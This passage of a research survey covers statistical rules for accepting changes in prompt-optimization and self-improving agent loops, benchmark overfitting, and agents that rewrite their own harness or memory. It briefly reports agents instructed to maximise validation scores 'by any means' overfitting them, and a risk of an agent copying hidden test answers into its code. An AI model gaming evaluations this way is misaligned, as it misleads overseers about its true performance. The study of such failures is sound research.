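Reusing the same questions may even offer some protection against harmful changes. Suppose the current version is truly at 60% but scored 75% through luck. A candidate that is truly at 65% will usually lose to it, but so will most harmful candidates. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The effect is weaker if new candidates inherit the current version's luck, because they then score too high as well.

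When the selection set was a new draw of 64 TREC questions in every round, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and a larger share of the accepted changes were harmful. The loops gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This was a single exploratory comparison with three runs per condition, so it only suggests that fresh questions can make greedy acceptance worse.

### Prompt optimizers and better starting points

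A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. When Hu and Tang repeated the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the gain from the first rewrite was about as large as the final gain. So they also started the loop from a competent instruction that the same model had written in an earlier run.

They applied the same check to two published prompt optimizers. In GEPA, a language model rewrites the instruction based on failures on small batches of training questions. GEPA builds up a pool of versions and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed pool of instructions, then searches it using validation scores.

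The table compares the gains on the selection set with the real gains on 600 held-out questions. The first two number columns are for 16 selection questions, and the next two are for 256.

| System | Task | Reported, 16 | Real, 16 | Reported, 256 | Real, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
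| | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation questions and a strong starting point, GEPA's validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's developers measured their published results on separate test questions, so this doesn't discredit those results. It is a problem for users who take the improvement in validation score as an estimate of their real gain.

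A larger validation set made GEPA's reports much more accurate without improving its results. Hu and Tang gave each run the same number of scored answers, so when GEPA started from the one-sentence prompt, it could build a pool of about 91 versions with 16 validation questions but only 9 with 256. The extra search with the smaller set made up for the noisier selection. MIPROv2 searched almost the same pool of instructions in both conditions, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC in all five pairs of runs.

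For the competent start, Hu and Tang planned four runs per condition and added four more after seeing the results. Adding data after seeing results is one of the practices that raised the false-positive rate in simulations by Simmons and colleagues. But Hu and Tang report the planned and added runs separately, and both sets show the same pattern.

### Checking a loop's gain on unused questions

The simplest remedy is to score the starting version and the current version on questions that the loop never used for selection. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average, and their typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. Scoring both versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. This takes 128 extra answers per run, a tenth as many as the loop uses to score its candidates.

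The true gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so the remaining error was almost as large as the gain. Sixty-four unused questions are enough to show that a reported 25-point gain is mostly luck, but Hu and Tang estimate that establishing a 3-point improvement takes a few hundred. If the selection set is large, a small check can be less accurate than the loop's reported gain. With 256 selection questions, the reported gains were too high by 1.8 points and had a typical error of 4.7, compared with 6.7 for the check on 64 unused questions.

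### PACE and guarantees for single decisions

A loop could instead require stronger evidence before it accepts a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. The current and proposed versions answer the same questions, one at a time. The wealth grows by half when only the proposed version is right and falls by half when only the current version is right. As in McNemar's test, questions that both versions get right or both get wrong don't count, so they leave the wealth unchanged. The loop accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

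If the proposed version is no better, the game is at best fair, and a player who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit applies no matter how often the system checks the running total, so PACE can stop early without raising its error rate.

The weakness is low power on small sets. Seven wins in a row bring the wealth to only 17.1, so a change needs at least eight wins to pass. On a 16-question selection set, that means a gain of at least 50 percentage points.

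ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection questions from GSM8K. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it was a large and known improvement. Over five runs with the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance kept 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no gain on 120 separate questions. PACE kept only the real improvement, one change per run. Both rules gained 57 points. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE, so this experiment supports testing changes in general more than it supports the betting game.

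In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model sampled its answers at random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them brought no real gain. PACE kept fewer than one change per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, though Hu and Tang did not find such a loss in their preregistered runs.

PACE's guarantee covers one decision at a time. Across 99 useless proposals, a 5% limit on each decision allows about five false acceptances on average, which is no better than the 4.2 from greedy acceptance in the loop where no change helps. PACE stayed well below this limit in the experiments. Even the single-decision limit assumes that the candidate was chosen independently of the questions, and Hu and Tang point out that this fails if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses its selection set.

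### One error budget for a whole run

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose REUSE, a rule for accepting changes. With at least 95% probability, every change it accepts over a whole run is a real improvement. They identify three sources of false acceptances. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Testing in many rounds creates more opportunities for a change to pass by chance. And when the proposer learns from earlier scores, it can adapt its later candidates to the specific questions in the selection set.

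Standard corrections for multiple tests can deal with the number of candidates and rounds, but not with the proposer's adaptation. REUSE limits that adaptation by telling the proposer only which change it accepted, if any. Everything the proposer knows about the selection set is then a list of past decisions. For any given list, the next candidates would have been the same whatever the questions were, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE divides its total error allowance among all the lists that could occur. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, the allowance for one candidate is

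0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds in which the loop accepted a change. With eight candidates per round, the allowance is 0.0016 in the first round. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

REUSE uses part of the allowance to test whether the candidate is better and the rest to calculate a minimum gain. If half the allowance goes to the test, a candidate needs at least 11 wins without a loss in the first round, and at least 53 in round 100. On 2,000 questions, 53 wins are a gain of less than 3 points, which a good change might achieve. On 16 questions, the rule would soon be unable to accept any candidate.

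In the experiment, a Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used a selection set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Sun and colleagues ran each method 30 times with each size of selection set and measured true gains on another 50,000 examples. A false acceptance is an accepted change that brought no gain on those 50,000 examples.

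| Rule | True gain, 2,000 | Accepted per run | False, all runs | True gain, 10,000 | Accepted per run | False, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Test at 5% for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| 5% divided equally among all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

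A method that keeps a population of good versions had the highest false-acceptance rate, 20.7%. Greedy acceptance reached 19%, and REUSE had no false acceptances. The 5% test is similar to PACE but uses a fixed number of examples. It had four false acceptances among about 192 with the smaller selection set, while REUSE had none among about 96, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

REUSE improves most clearly on dividing the 5% equally among all possible tests, which also prevented false acceptances but missed most of the available gain with 2,000 examples. REUSE made the history of the run more trustworthy than greedy acceptance did, but its final system was no better. With 2,000 examples, greedy acceptance exaggerated its gain by only 0.43 points, far less than in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions.

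### TAME and the price of certainty

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) describes acceptance rules by four choices: a tolerance, an anchor, a margin and the evaluation data. The tolerance is how far the score in a category of task may fall below its anchor, which is a reference score for that category. The margin is how much the average score must rise before the loop accepts a change. The evaluation data can be one reused set or fresh questions for every decision.

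For fresh questions, TAME includes a formula for the largest error one should expect in a measured gain. If the current and the proposed version answer the same N questions, spread equally over the categories, the measured average gain is within ν of the true gain with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where

ν = √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

Measuring a gain to within 2 points with 95% certainty (ν = 0.02, δ = 0.05) requires N = 2 × ln(40)/0.0004, or about 18,400 questions, for a single decision. Making 100 decisions with an overall certainty of 95% would require about 41,500 fresh questions for each decision, or over 4 million in total.

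A reused set needs far fewer questions if the proposer sees only whether the loop accepted each change. Under Hamm and Zhang's formula for this case, which builds on REUSE, one set of about 160,000 questions would be enough for 100 decisions with up to five acceptances.

These numbers are so large because the formula guarantees the interval however often the two versions disagree, even if they disagree on every question. If they disagree on 10% of questions, the usual normal approximation gives an interval of plus or minus 2 points with about 960 questions instead of 18,400. With 21% disagreement, it takes about 2,000. Most researchers would accept that approximation.

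When Hamm and Zhang enforced the strict conditions of their theorems in simulations, none of the 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average. But with 100 questions in each of six categories, the required margin was 19 points, and the loops accepted only one change in 18,000 runs.

Smaller margins already helped in their experiments with a language model. They started Qwen3-4B with a strong prompt for six kinds of reasoning task, which left few improvements to find, and used 50 fresh questions per category for each decision. Without a margin, 54 of 120 accepted changes brought no gain, and the average fell noticeably at some point in 7 of 10 runs. A margin of one standard error prevented these drops in all 10 runs and cut the number of accepted changes by two thirds. The final gain was 3.4 points, about the same as the 3.7 points without a margin. A margin of two standard errors reduced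 the gain to 1.3 points.

The anchor protects against category losses that don't show in the average. In another experiment, without an anchor, the prompt in use lost more than 20 points in at least one category at some point in 13 of 30 runs. In one of those runs, the first accepted change raised the average from 39% to 61% while accuracy on simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. When each category was anchored to its starting score or to its best score so far, none of 30 runs had a loss of more than 20 points. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so a test of only the final prompt would have missed every loss.

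If the loop compares each category only with the current version and allows a 5-point loss each time, ten accepted changes could lower a category's score by 50 points. Comparing with the starting score instead limits the total loss to about 5 points. This protection slows improvement, because the loop has to reject changes that help on average but hurt one category. In this experiment, greedy acceptance gained 44 points, and the rule anchored to the starting scores gained 37.

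### Whether stricter rules produce better systems

Hu and Tang's preregistered runs did not show the improvement in the final system that accepting fewer bad changes should bring. They tested three alternatives to greedy acceptance. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used pilot runs to estimate how good proposals usually are, and accepted a candidate only if its true gain was probably positive given that estimate.

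With 16 selection questions, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. McNemar's test did worst where real improvements were available. Only one change passed it in eight runs of the 7B model on TREC, and the average gain was 1.8 points, compared with 14.0 for greedy acceptance. With so few questions, even a rewrite that truly adds 10 points rarely passes the test.

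The same rules had looked better when tested on single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew 16 fresh questions for each decision, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared in whole runs, since a current version whose score was high by luck already makes greedy acceptance stricter. Hu and Tang didn't test that explanation directly. They also didn't test PACE or REUSE in their preregistered runs, so the result doesn't rule out that some strict rules help.

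In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) report better results with TRUST, a rule that limits the expected share of seriously harmful changes among those accepted over a whole run and applies an easier test to changes that look promising. On two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted made the system worse, compared with 45.6% under greedy acceptance. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the rules they compared, 24.8 points. The limit on harmful changes is guaranteed only if the rule's correction for reused questions is at least as large as the bias that reuse causes, and users have to choose that correction themselves.

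A strict acceptance rule is most useful when people rely on every intermediate version, as with an assistant that updates itself while in use, or when a bad change is hard to undo. If only the final version matters and a large held-out set is available, it may work just as well to accept every change that scores better and then test the final version on the held-out set.

### Test sets that many people reuse

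Machine learning researchers have in effect run a selection loop on public benchmarks for years. They try an idea, look at the test score, and keep what works. In theory, this could make scores on an old test meaningless. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checks for this in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image collections, using new test sets built by the original procedures. Models were considerably less accurate on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Gains that came from fitting the old test should have shrunk. The study instead attributes the lower scores to slightly harder images.

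*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants can adapt their submissions to their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set determines the final ranking. Roelofs et al. compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, a result that *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls deeply surprising.

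*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows exceptions in which public and final scores differ widely, and *The Ladder* (2015) cites complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. The leaderboard described in *The Ladder* updates a participant's score only after a clear improvement. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in this leaderboard that leads to severe overfitting on small test sets.

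Test set size explains much of the difference between these benchmarks and the loops that Hu and Tang studied. ImageNet models are usually scored on 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points at 75% accuracy. With 99 useless proposals, as in the earlier calculation, the winner's curse would add only about half a point, too little to change most rankings.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer another explanation, which is that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. A description that short has little room for details about particular test questions. The researchers had an AI agent develop models for eight tasks using a validation set. A second agent, without access to the validation set, largely matched the first agent's performance using the training data and a description of the best method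 in at most 32 tokens. Agents also did as well when they were told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, not its score.

The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents performed more than 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data, and short descriptions did not reproduce this advantage. The reassuring history of ImageNet therefore may not apply to an agent that can see the questions used for selection and has a strong incentive to raise its score.

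Bertran and colleagues calculate how far a validation score could be from true accuracy when an agent makes up to 50 attempts and learns only which ones were improvements. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 16 examples, the same formula gives 42 and 83 points, so it offers little reassurance about very small selection sets.

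## Agents that rewrite their own code and memory

A coding agent can change more than its instructions, because it can edit the software around its language model. This software, called the harness, includes the prompts, the tools the model can use, any memory it keeps between tasks, and the code that decides what happens next. In one experiment, an agent that rewrote its own harness went from solving 20.0% of a set of real programming tasks to solving 50.0%. A gain of 30 points is too large to be evaluation noise. Doubts remain about the choice of tasks, the extra computation, whether another run would do as well, and whether the new agent is better at anything else.

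### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Practical AI agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with benchmark scores.

The system starts with one simple agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests a general improvement, and the parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. The language model stays the same. The new agent joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

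An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

where a is its score as a fraction and c is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27. The search therefore keeps returning to promising agents that it has hardly tried. In the SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent twice fell below the score of a parent, and greedy acceptance would have ended it there.

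Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system tested in stages. Every new agent got 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code got another 50. Only agents that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive got 140 more.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. In the fixed-improver version, the starting agent writes every change to every agent. The greedy version always modifies the best agent so far. The version without an archive always modifies the latest working agent. The table shows the best scores on SWE-bench and on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents used the model o3-mini to solve the Polyglot tasks.

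| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed improver | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

With a fixed improver, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not require the improver to get better. Zhang and colleagues credit the other 11 points to self-improvement, reasoning that an agent that programs better also writes better changes to its own code. Consistent with this explanation, 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the improver was fixed.

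But each version ran only once on SWE-bench, and the full run cost about $22,000, versus $10,000 with the fixed improver. The two improvers also worked on different agents for most of the run, so this comparison cannot replace a swap test.

### The tasks behind the 30 points

The first 60 tasks all come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, Django and Sphinx. These 60 give about as much information as 30 tasks drawn at random, by Qiu's estimates for this benchmark. The later 140 tasks include other projects, such as Astropy.

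The gain is too large for chance and the winner's curse alone to explain. If both scores come from 200 tasks, the gain's standard error is about 4.5 points. Even if all 80 agents had been equally good, the winner's curse would have added only about 9 points. The model that suggests changes also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, so the agents could have copied answers into their code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of copying.

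Checking the result on the full benchmark was feasible for Polyglot. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection and 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7, on all 225. The agent did improve, but by less than the 50-task result suggested.

The starting agent scored low on Polyglot with o3-mini, but it scored 32.0 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the tasks, and the evolved agent scored 33.3. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6 and 36.8. Much of the gain with o3-mini may therefore come from fixing difficulties that model had with the starting tools.

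### Repeated attempts on the same budget

Some of the system's changes gave the model finer control over files. Others had the agent make several attempts at each task and use a model to choose the best one. The starting agent could have done that without any self-improvement, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it with extra attempts.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a newer method of evolving harnesses. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves on the command line. Every method got five attempts per task, and the scores are averages over two runs.

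Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution tries five successive versions of one harness on all the tasks, while harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task. In one condition, the methods had no access to the tests that decide whether a solution is correct, so they relied on self-evaluation. In the other, they used the test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

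| Method | Without test results | With test results, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the starting harness scored about 68. Harness evolution came last in both conditions, although some of the gaps are small. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unchanged starting harness scored 59.4 in one set of runs and 56.9 in another, so a difference of two or three points on one model means little.

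Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gap in pass@1 when test results are available, with 82.0 for parallel sampling and 69.7 for harness evolution. The comparison is uneven because the 82.0 comes from using the tests to choose the best of five attempts, while the 69.7 comes from single attempts with the chosen harness. Still, the chosen harness scored only about 2 points higher than the original, even on the tasks used to develop it.

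Parallel sampling has to start again on every new task, while a good harness can be reused without further search. To test for this advantage, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average score across the three models was 63.2 both before and after the harness evolved. Evaluation noise alone probably gives this change a standard error of about 3 points, so the evolved harness could still have been a few points better, but an improvement near 30 points would have been obvious.

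This is a reason for caution about the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, but it does not fully explain the gain. The models in the Terminal-Bench study already solved most tasks with a simple harness, and evolution ran for only five rounds. Extra attempts without test results added about 4 points in that study, which suggests that they account for only part of the 30 points.

Changing the harness helped much more in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with sequential refinement and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its harness during the game. It scored higher with rewriting on 19 of the 25 games and lower on four, a split that would rarely occur by chance (p = .003). GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench,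 the gains were 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. The agents adapted to one game at a time, so the results show that rewriting a harness can be a good use of a budget, but not that the new harness would help with other games.

### Repeated runs and task order

A self-improving agent's later performance depends on what it happened to learn early, so two runs with the same settings can end up performing very differently. Researchers can study this with fewer resources by using agents that change only their memory. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two published methods of this kind. In Agent Workflow Memory, the agent writes down the steps that led to each success. In ReasoningBank, the agent also draws general lessons from failures and looks up the most relevant ones before each new task.

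The agent, based on GPT-5-mini, worked through 812 tasks on simulated websites in WebArena and 910 in VisualWebArena, which also requires interpreting images. After each task, the method received the true outcome, success or failure. Ye and colleagues ran each condition three times, once in the benchmark's usual task order and twice in different random orders. A WebArena run cost about $25.

| Method | Task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
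|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Usual | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| | Random | 49.1, 49.8 | 52.4, 52.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Usual | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| | Random | 49.8, 50.7 | 56.0, 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than no memory when tasks came in the usual order, but about 4.5 points lower when they came in random order. The gain is not statistically significant (p = .23), and it was still not significant with six runs per condition (1.4 points, p = .07). The losses are far larger than the variation between runs. WebArena's usual order starts with easier tasks, which may let the agent collect sound lessons before it reaches hard tasks. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in every order.

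Task order also affected WebArena scores with two other models. With GPT-OSS-120B, ReasoningBank scored 40.5 in the usual order and 37.0 in a random order, while the model without memory scored 40.6. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank scored 51.0 in the usual order and 48.0 in a random order, while the model without memory scored 49.0.

Ye and colleagues read part of the agents' memories and found wrong lessons that had spread. In one task, the agent had to check whether it could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university within an hour. The map page did not show a route, so the agent estimated the time from the straight-line distance. It correctly answered yes and saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this method entered the memory, the more often the agent used it in later map tasks. Giving the memory-writing model the marking criteria, error messages and clearer instructions raised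 ReasoningBank's score in the first random order from 49.8 to 52.7, still below the score without memory.

The study also reports that memory makes results vary more between runs. On the GitLab tasks in WebArena, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation between runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, but in only 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on task order. Agents without memory also varied by several points, so single runs are unreliable with or without memory.

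The Darwin Gödel Machine was run more than once only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the method can repeat its success on those tasks, although the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from about 1 to 14 points.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran a related search 12 times per setting. They used the selection rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that picks parents by how well their descendants perform. On held-out tasks, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained an average of 4.2 points over the starting agent on HumanEval+ and 6.6 points on Polyglot, both programming benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the average gains were 3.9 and 3.7 points.

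With 12 runs, these gains can be distinguished from noise. The final scores had standard deviations of 2.4 to 4.7 points between runs, and the unchanged starting agent's scores varied by 2.2 to 2.8. If we compared one run of each agent, the starting agent would score higher 8% to 21% of the time, depending on the setting. Differences between two search methods are harder to detect. Darzi and colleagues propose a rule that scores code changes before running them, and with GPT-4o on HumanEval+ it beat the Huxley-Gödel rule by 1.9 points. After 12 runs of each, the 95% interval was −0.9 to 4.7, which includes zero.

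These agents consisted of a prompt and a short loop that retries once, and some already solved over 80% of the tasks. They therefore had less to gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent. The results do not contradict the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, but they show that a single run can establish little about a smaller difference, such as one between two improvers.

### Transfer to new tasks and models

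An agent that has become a better programmer should do better on tasks that played no part in its development. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That is almost as good as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent, a gain of about one standard error. The SWE-bench agent also worked with other models. On 200 tasks, it raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

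In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the changes by giving the agent more attempts to compare. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines base each change on one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine sometimes shows the agent its attempts at two different tasks, so that it can look for a recurring weakness. At other times it shows the agent one of its own attempts alongside an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive. Both comparisons use stored attempts, so they need no extra testing.

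With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the language model, the system's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks it evolved on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same start, also using 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. Liu and colleagues then froze both final agents and tested them on two benchmarks that neither search had used: SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

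| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 26.7 | 55.0 |

On a favourable reading, these gains are real product improvements. No selection took place on these tasks, so the winner's curse cannot have inflated the scores, and a user would notice a gain of 10.0 or 13.3 points. The percentages suggest about 60 tasks per benchmark. With that many tasks, and without pairing results by task, each gain is about 1.4 standard errors and the two combined are about 2 standard errors. Paired results could make the evidence stronger.

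Tests with other models also support this reading. An agent that the same method evolved on 60 SWE-bench tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on those tasks from 50.0% to 66.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.0% to 75.0%. The search had never used either model. Together, the results make it very likely that the final agents are better than the starting ones.

These results give much less evidence about the process that produced them. The 15-point lead of Liu and colleagues' system over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot appears to rest on one run of each, and they acknowledge that cost limited the number of runs. Their tests of reduced versions suggest that scores vary between runs. Without the comparison between branches, their system scored 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though the Huxley-Gödel Machine has neither kind of comparison.

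Even if that lead is real, it comes from a search strategy that people designed. It doesn't show that agents late in a run are better at improving agents than the one that started it. An improver that never gets better could produce the same final agent and the same held-out gains by making a long series of useful changes.

### Larger budgets in 2026

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) tested how well nine models can improve a harness over a long period. Each model had up to 48 hours, 20 rounds and 1,000 steps to rewrite a simple harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rewriting model could measure its progress on 160 validation tasks, and the final harness was scored on 448 separate tasks. The rewriting model's own harness never changed, so the benchmark measures skill at improving an agent, and that model cannot itself get better during a run.

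The table shows some of the results. The validation column is the best validation score so far, averaged over the rounds.

| Harness | Search | Office work | General | Overall | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 | – |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| By Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| By Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
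| By Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 36.2 |
| Human-made | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 | – |

The overall gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, with a standard error of about 3. The largest are clearly real. The best evolved harness was about as good as the human-made one, which combines a specialised harness for each kind of task. Most of the improvement came from search tasks, where the starting harness had only a command line and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages. In office work, no model gained more than 3.3 points. The lead over the human-made harness on general tasks is two tasks out of 64.

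These gains probably overstate what the same models would achieve on ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses had scored higher in earlier trials. That is sensible for ranking models, but it leaves out tasks that a better harness would not help with. This may partly explain the contrast with Terminal-Bench, where the held-out gain was zero. The validation scores were also higher than the final scores for all nine models, by up to 7.8 points. Selection would produce such a gap, as would late changes that made the harness worse.

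An average gain can hide losses here too. When GLM-5.2 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model inside the harness, Qwen3.7-Max raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

Huang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max budgets of 24, 36 and 48 hours, with proportionally more rounds and steps. Both models' final scores rose with each increase, but each model had only one run per budget, and most models in the main experiment stopped before using their full budget. Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 rounds and about 200 steps, which the 36-hour budget would also have allowed, so its improvement from 36 to 48 hours must come from the extra time or from chance. Repeated runs at each budget would be needed to tell which. One run cost over $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol but less than $40 with GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Max, not counting the cost of running the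 agent being improved.

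## What 114 papers on recursive self-improvement report

Recursive self-improvement means a system's improvements help it make further improvements, ideally because its improver, the part that proposes changes, gets better. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors aim at this, but most of the evidence about them concerns the final agent. To find out how common this pattern is, Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 papers for *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* and recorded what each one claimed and which tests it reported.

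### Five claims and the evidence they need

A product claim is that the final system is better than the starting system when both get the same evaluation budget. The Mendel Gödel Machine improved on two benchmarks that its search had never used, which is evidence for such a claim. Chen and colleagues call such a test an audit because it is separate from the scores that the loop uses to accept changes. They distinguish four process claims, which need more evidence than an audit of the final system.

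Testing an accumulation claim, meaning a claim that performance keeps rising from round to round, requires audits at several rounds. One of the 114 papers describes ECG-RSI, a system that improves a model for reading electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on the questions that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, the gains accumulated but shrank, from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when scores fell on three of the benchmarks.

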